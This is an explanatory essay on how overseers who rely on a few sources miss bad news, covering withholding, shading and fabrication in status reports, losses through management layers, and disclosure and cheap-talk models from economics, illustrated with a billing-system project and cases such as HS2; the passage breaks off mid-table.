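# Filtered information and bad news: what reaches overseers who depend on a few sources

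## How an overseer comes to depend on a few sources

People in charge of large projects mostly learn about them from other people's reports. Suppose a company director has approved a new billing system. Once a month, its manager gives her two pages listing the money spent, the work finished and the expected launch date. She doesn't write software, has never met the supplier, and has a dozen other projects to look after. If the billing system runs into trouble, she will find out when the manager tells her or when the launch fails.

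Governments use the same arrangement for very large projects. The state-owned company HS2 Ltd is responsible for HS2, a high-speed railway under construction between London and Birmingham. According to the UK government's *Review of implications for the civil service and wider public sector*, HS2 Ltd managed the project and also provided "the vast bulk of the information" for officials and ministers. In June 2024 the company's official cost estimate was £54bn to £66bn in 2019 prices. The transport secretary has since given MPs a range of £87.7bn to £102.7bn in 2025 prices, as Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* reports. Inflation explains part of the difference, and the review traces the rise in costs to early underestimates and weak cost control, so the figures don't prove that anyone hid anything. But ministers who wanted to check whether the company was hiding something had to rely mostly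 on its own information.

An overseer, such as the director or the minister, is a person or body that must decide or supervise but cannot observe the facts directly. Economists call this a "principal". A source is anyone or anything that reports to the overseer, such as a subordinate, an adviser, an auditor or, increasingly, an AI system that summarises documents or reports on tasks it has carried out. An evaluator is a source that judges someone else's work or product, such as a consultant whom the director hires to inspect the billing system. Bad news is information that would lead the overseer to judge a project, product or person less favourably than before, so it depends on what the overseer already believes. A three-month delay is bad news to a director who expected the launch on time, but good news to one who expected a six-month delay.

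### Four forms of filtering

Filtering is any process that makes a report differ systematically from what the source knows or was given. Management textbooks often use the word more narrowly. O'Reilly's *Barriers to Effective Communication*, for example, uses it only for deliberate manipulation by the sender. The wider sense is more useful here because an overseer can miss the same fact even when nobody intends to hide it. There are four forms to distinguish.

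- Withholding is saying nothing about evidence one has, without stating anything false. The manager knows that the supplier missed a test date and leaves it out of the report.
- Shading is reporting a claim that nobody can check as better than one believes it to be. The manager privately gives the launch date a 40% chance and writes that he is "fairly confident".
- Compression is shortening a source text, which drops some content whether or not anyone intends it. An assistant cuts twelve pages to one, and the paragraph on failed refunds goes.
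- Fabrication is reporting facts or work that do not exist. The report lists a security test that nobody ran.

Some of these distortions are harder to catch than others. One visit to the test team would reveal that the security test was invented. Anyone who has the twelve pages can see what the one page leaves out. A report that only omits something contains no false sentences, so the director would have to learn of the missed test from somewhere else. Shading is harder still to catch, because one late launch doesn't refute "fairly confident". The director would have to compare many of the manager's forecasts with the outcomes to see that he habitually rounds up.

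A manager who wrongly believes that all is well, and reports it, is making an honest mistake, not filtering information. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) presents a probabilistic model that separates the two. It defines "error" as the manager's misjudgment of the true status, "bias" as his slanting of the status he perceives, and "distortion" as the combined effect of both. In the model, distortion can make the reported status differ greatly from the true status, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias.

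MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* draws on the records of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of all their reports were too optimistic. According to the article, people slant their reports because they want to look competent, fear for their jobs, or think there is still time to fix a problem before reporting it. Because of this last motive, much withholding seems to the person doing it like only a delay.

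### Why overseers accept so few sources

Time is the first thing that stops an overseer from asking more people. The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees the government's largest projects, and had 189 of them in its portfolio at the end of March 2026 (NISTA, 2026). The next day the government cut the portfolio to about 80. It said in *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* that it wanted to keep central oversight "proportionate and targeted". Departments now manage the other projects themselves. This may well be sensible, but it means the centre relies more on what departments tell it about those projects and checks less for itself.

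Overseers can also come to depend on a few sources because expertise is scarce. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a group of large firms were adopting AI. In a letter to the industry afterwards, APRA (2026) described boards that relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Internal audit would usually correct this, but many of the audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI systems.

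Secrecy further limits whom an overseer can consult. A defence minister can discuss a weapons programme only with people who hold the right clearance, and most of them work on it. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. According to APRA, firms often could not see what was behind the AI products they had bought, including the models and training data, which limited their ability to assess performance independently.

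Hiring a checker costs money and can also make the people being checked more guarded. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, studied state government projects in which auditors reviewed the project teams' status reports. Some teams saw the scrutiny as unfair and of no value to their work, and began to report defensively. The auditors read this as deceit or incompetence and increased the scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive still. This happened in only some of the projects, so it is not a general case against auditors. But a director who sends in a checker may learn less from the manager afterwards, and she has to weigh that loss against whatever the checker finds.

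### Bad news through four layers

So far the director has had one person between her and the facts. Larger organisations have several. Suppose that a tester discovers that the billing system cannot process refunds. The news has to pass a team leader, the project manager, the head of IT and the operations chief before it gets to the director. Suppose also that each of the four passes on bad news that has reached them with probability 0.8, which most people would consider a fairly candid workplace. The chance that the director hears about the refunds is

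0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

Now let her oversee 100 such projects, 20 of them in trouble, and assume that nobody ever raises a false alarm. She hears about roughly 8 of the 20. The other 12 are silent, and so are the 80 sound ones. Of the 92 projects about which she has heard nothing bad, 12 are in trouble, or about 13%. Before any reports came in she would have said 20%. Silence has told her something, but much less than she probably supposes. In symbols, the probability of trouble given silence is

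0.2 × (1 − 0.41) / [0.2 × (1 − 0.41) + 0.8] ≈ 0.13.

| Layers between the fact and the overseer | Chance that bad news arrives | Chance of trouble, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 13% |

With ten layers, the last figure would be 18%, and silence would be almost worthless as evidence. False alarms would make silence even less reassuring, because fewer of the silent projects would be sound. The calculation also treats the 0.8 as fixed, but a source who considers how the overseer will interpret his silence may behave differently.

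The 20% is a plausible starting point. Of the 189 British projects, 17 were exempt from rating, according to BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track*. NISTA's report shows 34 of the remaining 172 as red, which is also 20%. A red rating signals significant issues that need urgent attention, but NISTA stresses that it does not mean failure. The director has no such table, and if she estimated the rate of trouble from the bad news that had reached her in the past, she would put it at 8%.

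The multiplication goes back to a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) restate and extend in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. In their illustration, 90% of a message survives the first step and 95% of that survives the second, so 85.5% arrives. If every step preserves the same fraction α, a hierarchy of n levels preserves α to the power n − 1. They reject the view of the economists Marris and Mueller that errors add up along the chain. Addition would put the loss in the billing example at 80% instead of 59%, which is too high because each layer can stop only what reaches it.

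The loss Williamson described occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want. For evidence he drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl in turn, each from the previous copy, and the drawing ended up as a recognisable cat. Accidents like that are as likely to affect good news as bad. They still leave the overseer with too favourable a picture, because when a report of trouble drops out, what remains looks like a project on schedule.

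The 0.8 may not hold steady as layers multiply. Some economists expect it to rise, since a middle manager who knows that his superiors will recheck a proposal can risk sending up doubtful ones, while psychologists expect it to fall. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2014) tested this on 9,765 employee ideas at a large consumer goods company, where middle managers decided which ideas went up for company-wide evaluation. Managers in business units with steeper hierarchies sent fewer up. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, the drop came mainly when people believed that their efforts gave them little control over the outcome, and fear of negative feedback seemed to matter little. The result is suggestive at best, because the ideas were suggestions for improvement rather than bad news and the company had only three main business units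 to compare. If it carries over to bad news, the table overstates how much reaches the top of tall organisations.

### Why filtering is hard to measure

The director's 0.8 is invented, and real measurements are rare. To measure filtering, a researcher needs both the report and the truth, and ideally some evidence of what the source knew, because otherwise honest error will look like concealment. Companies rarely share their status reports, and the truth about a half-built project may stay unclear for years. Even for the figure of 60% biased reports, the MIT Sloan Management Review article doesn't explain how true status was determined. Several of the article's other findings rely on what managers said they had done on a recent project or would do on a hypothetical one.

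NISTA's ratings present the same difficulty. The officials who own the projects rate them every quarter, but NISTA substitutes its own rating if, in the past six months, it has actively supported the project or the project has had an independent review. A difference between the two groups of ratings does not by itself show that owners filter bad news, because a red rating brings a project more support from NISTA. The independently rated projects therefore probably include more of the troubled ones, and they would look worse even if every owner were frank.

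Inquiries into famous disasters establish both the facts and who told whom, but these cases are selected on failure, since they are famous because the reporting failed. In the example of the 20 troubled projects, if the director rescues each of the 8 she hears about and the other 12 collapse, investigators who study only the collapses will find a blocked warning every time. They will conclude that the organisation always suppresses bad news, even though 8 of the 20 warnings reached the director and led to a rescue.

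The bias can also affect how we judge warnings that did arrive. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that a consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March and that some senior White House officials learned of it in April, while some lawmakers complained that Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The warning looks decisive in hindsight, but many projects that turn out well also produce alarming memos, which no one investigates afterwards. Without a count of those memos, we can't say how seriously a reasonable overseer should have taken this warning.

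Better evidence comes from checks that record what happened whether or not anything goes wrong. One is the back-check, which measures the same thing again to test whether the first report was true. The director could have another department rerun ten tests, chosen at random from those the manager lists as passed, so that the manager can't prepare for them. Automatic sensors do something similar without a second inspector. For example, a counter in the software can log every failed payment, but it measures nothing else, and somebody has to make sure that the manager can't switch it off.

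Records of the source's own actions show what he believed. If the manager reports that a launch will happen in June but extends the contract for the old billing system to December that same week, the extension is better evidence of his expectations than the report. To learn whether a change in the terms of reporting has any effect, it is best to assign the change at random. A company with forty projects could randomly choose twenty to get an outside reviewer. If the director chose the twenty herself, she would send reviewers to the projects she was already worried about, which would bias the comparison in the same way as NISTA's.

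### Five questions to ask of any source

The same five questions apply to the billing manager's report, an auditor's certificate and an AI system's account of its own work.

1. Who chooses the source? A company that picks its own inspector can pick a lenient one.
2. Who pays it? An inspector who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please whoever awards it.
3. What may it see? An evaluator who sees only a prepared demonstration can report honestly and still miss the fault.
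4. Who controls what it publishes? A finding that the evaluated company can delete may never reach the overseer.
5. Does anyone check it? Without a back-check or something like it, a false report and a true one cost the source the same.

The first four together determine an evaluator's independence, meaning how far its selection, pay, access and right to publish lie outside the control of the party it judges. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which the international organisation of national audit offices first endorsed in 2007, sets out much the same list for state auditors. Its eight principles include appointment by a process independent of the executive, a budget that the executive does not control, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide the content and timing of reports and to publish them. According to the preamble, no audit office meets all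 of the detailed provisions.

The fifth question has no real counterpart in the declaration. The principle on follow-up concerns whether audited bodies act on the auditors' recommendations. None of the eight principles requires anyone to repeat a sample of audits to check the findings, so an office could comply with all of them without ever having had a report tested.

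## Why silence should reveal bad news, and when it does not

The director could prevent false reports by having an outside laboratory test the billing system and sign a certificate stating what share of the tests it passed. The certificate goes to the project manager, who can show it to her or keep it to himself. He can't alter it, and she would spot a forgery at once. Since he can't fabricate or shade the result, he can hide a bad one only by withholding the certificate.

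Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both argued that a seller who knows more about his product than the buyer does would gain nothing by hiding bad news. In Milgrom's account, buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable to the product. Economists call this reasoning "unravelling" because silence stops concealing the best result, then the next best, and so on.

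### From the best result down to the worst

Suppose the certificate can show 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of tests passed, with equal probability. The manager wants the director to think as well of the system as possible, and the director knows he has the certificate. If she read nothing into his silence, she would guess the average, 60%.

1. A manager with 100% shows the certificate, because 100 is better than 60.
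2. The director now knows that a silent manager doesn't have 100%. The average of the other four results is 50%, so a manager with 80% shows his certificate too.
3. That leaves 20%, 40% and 60%, with an average of 40%. The manager with 60% speaks up.
4. The average of the last two is 30%, so the manager with 40% speaks up as well.
5. Only 20% remains. A silent manager must have the worst result, and he may as well show it.

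The argument doesn't require managers to go through these rounds in real time. Suppose managers are expected to keep a certain group of results quiet, and the director knows which results are in the group. If the group contains more than one result, its average is lower than its best result, so the manager with the best result would gain by disclosing it, and the group can't last. The same reasoning applies to a continuous scale. If every value from 0 up to any threshold t above zero stays hidden, the average hidden value is t/2, and every manager with a value between t/2 and t would rather disclose it.

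This result is surprising because the director learns everything even though the manager has no interest in honesty and nobody orders him to disclose anything. If the argument held everywhere, a law against lying would make laws that compel disclosure unnecessary. With the four layers, silence left only a 13% chance of trouble. Here the manager considers how the director will read his silence, and the director learns as much from it as from a confession.

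### What has to be true for this to work

The argument needs five things at once.

- The manager has the evidence, and the director knows that he has it.
- She can verify whatever he shows her.
- Showing it costs him nothing.
- He wants her to think as well of the project as possible, and she knows this.
- She works out what his silence implies, and he expects her to.

Incomplete disclosure sometimes does little harm. Suppose that disclosure has a cost, perhaps because the certificate would reveal a supplier's trade secrets to competitors. Let the cost be 0.1 and the project's value be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. At the threshold value t, the manager is indifferent between showing the certificate, which leaves him with t − 0.1, and staying silent, which leads the director to value the project at t/2, the average for projects below the threshold. These are equal when t = 0.2.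 The manager therefore withholds the certificate for any project worth less than 0.2. The director still knows that a project without a certificate is poor, but she cannot tell how poor.

Other failures are more serious. If the director can't verify a manager's claim, such as that he is "fairly confident" about June, she can't begin to infer bad news from silence, because managers with poor prospects can make the same claim. Some sources also don't want to look good. A project owner who hopes for more support from NISTA might prefer a red rating. If the director can't tell which kind of manager she has, a missing certificate could mean either that the result was bad or that it was too good for his purposes.

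The assumption that probably fails most often is that the director knows what evidence the manager has. In the example she knew because she ordered the certificate herself. Usually she doesn't know which tests anyone ran last month or whether the results are back, so the manager's silence could have an innocent explanation.

### When the source may have nothing to report

The accounting theorist Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information that would not hurt the business. His example was the annual earnings forecast. Releasing it would change the share price but not the distribution of the firm's future earnings, so harm to the business can't explain why managers withhold it. Dye's explanation was that investors can't be sure a silent manager has a forecast at all. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

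In a simple version, the project's value is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The source has evidence of the value with probability p, and otherwise has nothing to show. The overseer knows p, but a source without evidence cannot prove that he lacks it. A source with evidence shows it if the value is above a threshold t and keeps quiet if it is below.

The overseer then faces two kinds of silence. A fraction 1 − p of all sources have no evidence, and the average value of their projects is 1/2. A fraction p × t have evidence and are hiding it, and the average value of theirs is t/2. So the average value behind a silence is

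[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].

A source exactly at the threshold gets t if he speaks and this average if he doesn't, and he must be indifferent between the two. Setting the average equal to t and rearranging gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

With p = 0.75, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3, so a source who has evidence withholds it if the value is in the bottom third. Unravelling stops there because sources with no evidence raise the average value among those who stay silent. A source with a certificate for 0.3 gets 0.3 by showing it and 0.33 by staying silent.

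Suppose the director oversees 120 such projects. The managers of 90 have evidence, and the managers of the other 30 don't. Among the 90 with evidence, 60 have values above 1/3 and report them, while 30 have values below 1/3 and say nothing. The director therefore hears nothing about 60 projects, and in half of them the manager is hiding something. All 30 hidden values are in the bottom third, and so, by chance, are 10 of the 30 that no one has evidence about. That makes 40 of the 60 silent projects, so silence raises the probability of a value in the bottom third from one in three to two in three.

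The director in this example values a silent project at 1/3, which is right on average. But she can't tell the half whose managers have nothing to show from the half whose managers are hiding a bad certificate, and this can be expensive. If finishing a project costs 0.3, she lets all 60 silent projects continue, because 1/3 is more than 0.3. In 27 of them, the manager is hiding a certificate that would have made her stop. The frank managers with nothing to show also lose out, because she values their projects at 1/3 when they are worth 1/2 on average.

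| Chance that the source has evidence (p) | Threshold below which he withholds it (t) | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent source is hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |

Because values are spread evenly, the threshold is also the share of sources with evidence who withhold it. It falls slowly at first as the overseer becomes surer that evidence exists. When she is 90% sure, sources still withhold evidence that falls in nearly the whole bottom quarter. The original argument comes close to holding only when she is almost certain.

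This suggests that the director could fix the problem easily by finding out which certificates exist, without having to see every one. She could ask the laboratory to send her a note whenever it delivers a result, without saying what the result was. The note raises p from 0.75 to 1 for that project, so the lack of a result can no longer explain the manager's silence. A published schedule of tests would do much the same, as would a log of the tests that a contractor or an AI agent has run.

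A manager who wants to be able to hide bad news by staying silent may do well to keep some good news to himself too. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, notes that a sender's success in concealing bad news through silence depends on how likely receivers think it is that he has news to disclose. If a manager reports every good result the day it arrives, the director learns that he usually has results, and she will notice when he stops. A manager who has always said little can go quiet without attracting attention.

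News from elsewhere can also force a source to speak. Suppose p is again 0.75, and a report on the same supplier's other customers convinces everyone that no project using its software can be worth more than 0.6. The whole calculation shrinks in proportion, so the threshold drops from 1/3 to 0.2. Before the report, a manager with a certificate for 0.25 kept quiet because silence got him 1/3. Now silence would get him only 0.2, so he shows the certificate, even though nothing about his own project has changed.

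Company announcements show a similar pattern. According to Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), shocks such as the 2008 stock market crash typically bring a flood of reports about the troubles of individual firms, while good economic news brings no comparable flood of good reports. The Stanford research describes executives who report good news quickly and hold bad news until the media are full of bad economic news. The harm that bad times do to firms explains part of the flood, but if it were the whole explanation, good times should produce a flood of good reports too.

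### Receivers who trust silence too much

In all these calculations the overseer draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests whether people do, using a laboratory game. A sender privately learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Receivers knew that every sender had a number, so Dye's excuse for silence was not available. By the unravelling argument, silence should have meant that the number was 1.

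Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers, and on average they guessed too high.

The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Senders' willingness to withhold was closely related to how they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders hid low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high. The receivers' guesses also followed from their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than just guessing carelessly.

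In an invented example, receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender stays silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 should then keep quiet, and a sender with a 3 should speak. The average number behind a silence is therefore 1.5, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high. If they lowered it to 1.5, a sender with a 2 would do better to show his number, and only the 1s would stay hidden. More sceptical receivers thus guess more accurately and also lead senders to reveal information they would otherwise have hidden.

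Credulity makes things worse in Dye's setting too. Suppose the director reads nothing into silence and still values a project at 0.5 when its manager is silent. With p = 0.75, managers will now withhold everything below 0.5 instead of everything below 1/3. The projects they are silent about are worth 0.35 on average, so she overvalues them by an average of 0.15, and there are more of them than before.

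Without repeated feedback, many receivers in the experiment remained insufficiently sceptical. Repeated feedback reduced this problem, probably because a receiver who finds out, round after round, that the missing number was a 1 or a 2 soon stops guessing 3.

Most overseers don't get this kind of lesson. If the billing system fails, the director may learn that a bad certificate existed. If it keeps running, however poorly, the certificate stays in the desk, and she never learns that the silence in March was hiding a 40% pass rate. Her position looks much more like that of the receivers who got no feedback. Investors are probably better placed. They have more practice than the participants in a laboratory game, much more money at stake, and regular feedback from the accounts that companies have to publish.

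### Do companies hold back bad news?

Outsiders can't see what a company's managers know, so researchers have to infer withholding from its effects. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for those effects in share prices. They reasoned that if managers release good news at once, partly through leaks, but store up bad news until it passes some threshold, bad announcements should contain more that is new to investors. Share prices should therefore fall further on bad announcements than they rise on good ones.

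For example, suppose one company has five pieces of good news, each worth £1 a share, and another has five pieces of bad news of the same size. The first company leaks four of its five pieces over several months. By the time of the official announcement, its price has already risen by £4, so it rises by only £1 more. The second company tells nobody until it has to, and its price falls by £5 in a day. Both companies have changed in value by the same amount, but the reaction to the bad announcement is five times as large.

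The data fitted the prediction, and Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers on average delay bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, NYCU's short review of the paper, they used abnormal returns (share price movements beyond what would normally be expected) around changes in dividends and managers' earnings forecasts, and ruled out four competing explanations.

The test infers delay indirectly, from how strongly investors react to bad news. Investors might react more strongly to a gloomy forecast simply because they believe it, since a manager has no obvious reason to make up lower profits, whereas a cheerful forecast could be a boast. NYCU's reviewer objects that the test also assumes the market prices new information efficiently. If investors overreact to losses, bad announcements would move prices more even when managers hadn't delayed anything.

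A change in American law gives some further evidence, but it has two possible explanations. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in 2000, stopped companies from giving important information to favoured analysts and investors before everyone else. According to the same review, the gap between reactions to bad and good news narrowed afterwards. Managers may have started releasing bad news sooner. But the rule also closed the channel through which good news used to leak, so more of it would arrive in the official announcement and produce a larger rise. That could have narrowed the gap even if managers released bad news no sooner than before.

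Baginski and three other accounting researchers found that the rule did not eliminate the delay. Terry College's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports that around this time managers began to forecast a range for earnings more often, instead of a single figure. Earlier researchers had not allowed for this change, so they overstated what the rule had achieved.

In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a model of Dye's type to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers face some obstacle to disclosure, such as having no information, 35% of the time, that they withhold information 17% of the time when they have it, and that they have information 24% of the time when they are silent. The third figure follows from the first two. Managers withhold information in about 11% of all cases (17% of the remaining 65%), which is 24%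 of the 46% of cases in which they are silent (35% plus 11%).

So by this estimate, the manager is hiding nothing in roughly three silences out of four. The simple example predicts less candour. With p = 0.65, its formula has sources withholding 37% of the evidence they have, and 41% of silent sources hiding something. Strategic withholding is also estimated to add only 3% to investors' uncertainty about earnings. These results depend on the model, because Bertomeu and colleagues could not observe what any manager knew. They also concern earnings, which appear in the accounts within months whatever the manager does, while the director's billing system has no equivalent of the annual accounts.

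More recently, Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2026) found in *Why Even the Best Managers Are Slow to Report Bad News* that managers of high ability take longer to report bad news. This bears on the assumption that a source will be penalized for silence, though the study does not repeat the share price test. According to an account of the research published by emlyon, a French business school, investors and lenders appear to tolerate the delays, possibly because such managers are hard to replace. They are more tolerant when a machine-learning analysis of the company's communications indicates a culture of strong integrity. If so, an overseer may notice the silence but excuse it because she needs the manager, who then has little reason to break it.

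### When silence can end in court

Some managers do announce bad news early. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, attributed this to the risk of lawsuits and of damage to a firm's reputation. In the United States, shareholders who lose money when a price collapses can sue, claiming that managers knew of the trouble and kept quiet. An early warning weakens that claim and leaves the price less far to fall when the results come out. Investors and analysts may also stop trusting a manager who surprises them.

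Billings, an accounting researcher at New York University, reports Skinner's finding that 25% of firms facing large, negative earnings news voluntarily warned investors. This is compatible with the finding by Kothari and colleagues that managers delay bad news on average, although people sometimes set the two against each other. Three quarters of the firms in Skinner's result gave no such warning. The result does contradict the simple threshold model, in which the worst news always stays hidden.

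*Managerial disclosures and shareholder litigation* (2005) models which news managers disclose and which they withhold. In the model, managers with no legal duty to disclose withhold sufficiently bad news and release the rest. When Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, imposes a duty, they release good news and sufficiently bad news but withhold moderately bad news. The good news they release also tends to be more precise than the bad.

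The example with p = 0.75 shows how a penalty can produce this pattern, along with a side effect. If a court fines sources 0.5 for hiding evidence of a value below 0.1, and always catches them, everyone with such evidence reports it. Silence then no longer includes the worst cases, so the average value among silent sources rises, and the threshold for reporting rises from 0.33 to 0.38. A source with a moderately bad value of 0.35, who used to report it, now keeps quiet. The share of sources with evidence who withhold it still falls, from 33% to 28%.

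It is less clear whether early warnings protect managers from lawsuits. In Skinner (1997), *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, voluntary disclosures were more frequent in quarters that led to litigation than in quarters that did not. Skinner's explanation was that managers have more reason to warn early when the news is worse, which is also when shareholders are most likely to sue, so the pattern does not show that warnings invite lawsuits. NISTA's independently rated projects raise the same problem.

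Changes in the law allow a better comparison because they alter the risk of a lawsuit without altering the news. According to the American Accounting Association, a 2019 study in its journal *The Accounting Review* concluded that lower litigation risk makes earnings forecasts less likely and less frequent. This supports Skinner's view that the threat of being sued gets managers to disclose information, although the forecasts counted include good news as well as bad.

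The billing manager doesn't face this threat. If the director finds the certificate in the manager's desk a year later, no shareholder will sue the manager, and he can say he was waiting for the retest.

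## Biased advisers, and when a second source helps

Most of what the billing manager tells the director is opinion, such as that June still looks achievable, the supplier is coping, or the team has the refunds in hand. He rarely has a certificate to hide, and she can't verify his opinions, so the unravelling argument doesn't apply. She may still learn something from them, provided she knows roughly how far his interests differ from hers.

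### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows the truth and an overseer who must act on what he tells her. They showed that, however he phrases his report, he in effect tells her only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

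Suppose again that the project's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The director wants her estimate to match the value, and the manager wants it to be 0.1 too high. He doesn't want it higher than that, perhaps because she would then expand a weak project and leave him to run it. If she took his figures literally, he would add 0.1 to each. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, so exact figures can't stay credible.

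The manager can be honest if he uses two vaguer messages. Suppose he calls every project worth less than 0.3 "poor" and every other project "sound". The overseer then values a poor project at 0.15, the middle of its range, and a sound one at 0.65. A manager whose project is worth exactly 0.3 would like her to think 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either estimate, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers "poor" for anything worse and "sound" for anything better, so he has no reason to lie.

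The director misses moderately bad news. The manager reports a project worth 0.35 as "sound", and she values it at 0.65. Of the projects reported as sound, two in seven are worth less than 0.5. In Dye's model the worst results were withheld, but here they are the ones that get through, because this manager wants the director's estimate to be only slightly too high, and calling a really bad project "sound" would raise it too far.

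A manager at the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1, so he can use at most two. At a bias of 0.25, the second range alone would fill the whole scale, so the manager never reports "poor" and the director learns nothing.

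| Manager's bias | Credible messages | Projects in the lowest range | Typical error in the director's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | worst 13% | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | worst 30% | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | worst 10% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | no separate range | 0.29 |

The manager doesn't benefit from this. The director knows his bias, so her estimates are right on average, and he dislikes her errors as much as she does. Both would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth, but he has no way to do so once he has seen a disappointing result.

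### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Crawford and Sobel took the adviser's bias as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an organisation can create bias in a worker who starts with none. The bias arises when a firm wants to reward effort but can judge the work only by a supervisor's opinion of it.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model with an example. A boss asks an employee to investigate and estimate a number. She has a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the true figure. To make him work, she pays him more the closer his estimate comes to hers. This works as long as he knows nothing of her view, because his best guess at her view is then his best guess at the truth. But if he can find out what she thinks, he'll earn more by doing that than by investigating the problem.

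Suppose the manager's evidence puts the delay to the billing system at 12 months, with a typical error of one month. The director's private guess has a typical error of two months. He overhears a remark suggesting that her guess is six months, though such remarks are typically off by about 2.2 months. If he wanted only to be right, he would give the remark a little weight and report 11.4 months. But he wants to match her guess as closely as he can, so he reports about nine. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know what he overheard. If she had told him outright that her guess was six months, he would have reported six months, and she would have learned nothing from his report.

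Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest, though they then have less reason to investigate. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that a firm has to choose between honesty and effort. They designed "integrity contracts," under which a worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The conflict is therefore avoidable in theory, but avoiding it in practice depends on someone writing such a contract, and an ordinary annual appraisal is very different from one.

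The Overcoming Bias post raises a different objection. If the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment and stop employees from comparing notes. But bosses surrounded by yes-men tend to let everyone know what they think. One explanation in the post is that bosses have bosses too. A head of IT whose staff disagree with him looks bad to the operations chief, so he makes sure they know what to agree with. That would be bad for the director at the top of four layers, who relies on information from below, because each layer would be copying the one above it.

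### Paying for early warning

A manager also has to think about what the director will do with bad news. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager who works on a project, forms a private view of its chance of success, and reports that view to the director. The director then decides whether to intervene. If the project continues, both eventually see how it turned out, and the director pays the manager accordingly.

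Some responses to a warning don't affect whether the project succeeds. If the director hears that the launch is in doubt, for example, she might extend the contract for the old billing system. The new system will still succeed or fail, and she can still base his pay on the result. Levitt and Snyder show that early warning costs her nothing in such cases. But if she cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended, and she loses her only evidence of how hard he worked.

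An invented example using their formulas shows how expensive this can get. A project earns £540,000 if it succeeds and loses £540,000 if it fails, so it is worth continuing only if its chance of success is above one half. If the manager doesn't work hard, that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If he does, it is the higher of two draws from the same range, which raises the average chance from one half to two thirds. Avoiding the extra effort is worth £10,000 to him. The director can't observe his effort and can't pay him less than a fixed minimum.

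If she never cancels anything, a bonus of £60,000 for success is just enough to make him work hard, since hard work raises his chance of earning it by one sixth. If she wants to cancel every project with a less than even chance of success, she has to pay him at least half the success bonus for admitting that he has one. But because he is then paid even when prospects are bad, he has less reason to work to avoid bad prospects, so she has to raise the success bonus as well.

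| Director's policy | Bonus for success | Bonus for admitting trouble | Bonus for failure | Manager's average bonus | Director's average gain after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | £60,000 | – | £0 | £40,000 | £140,000 |
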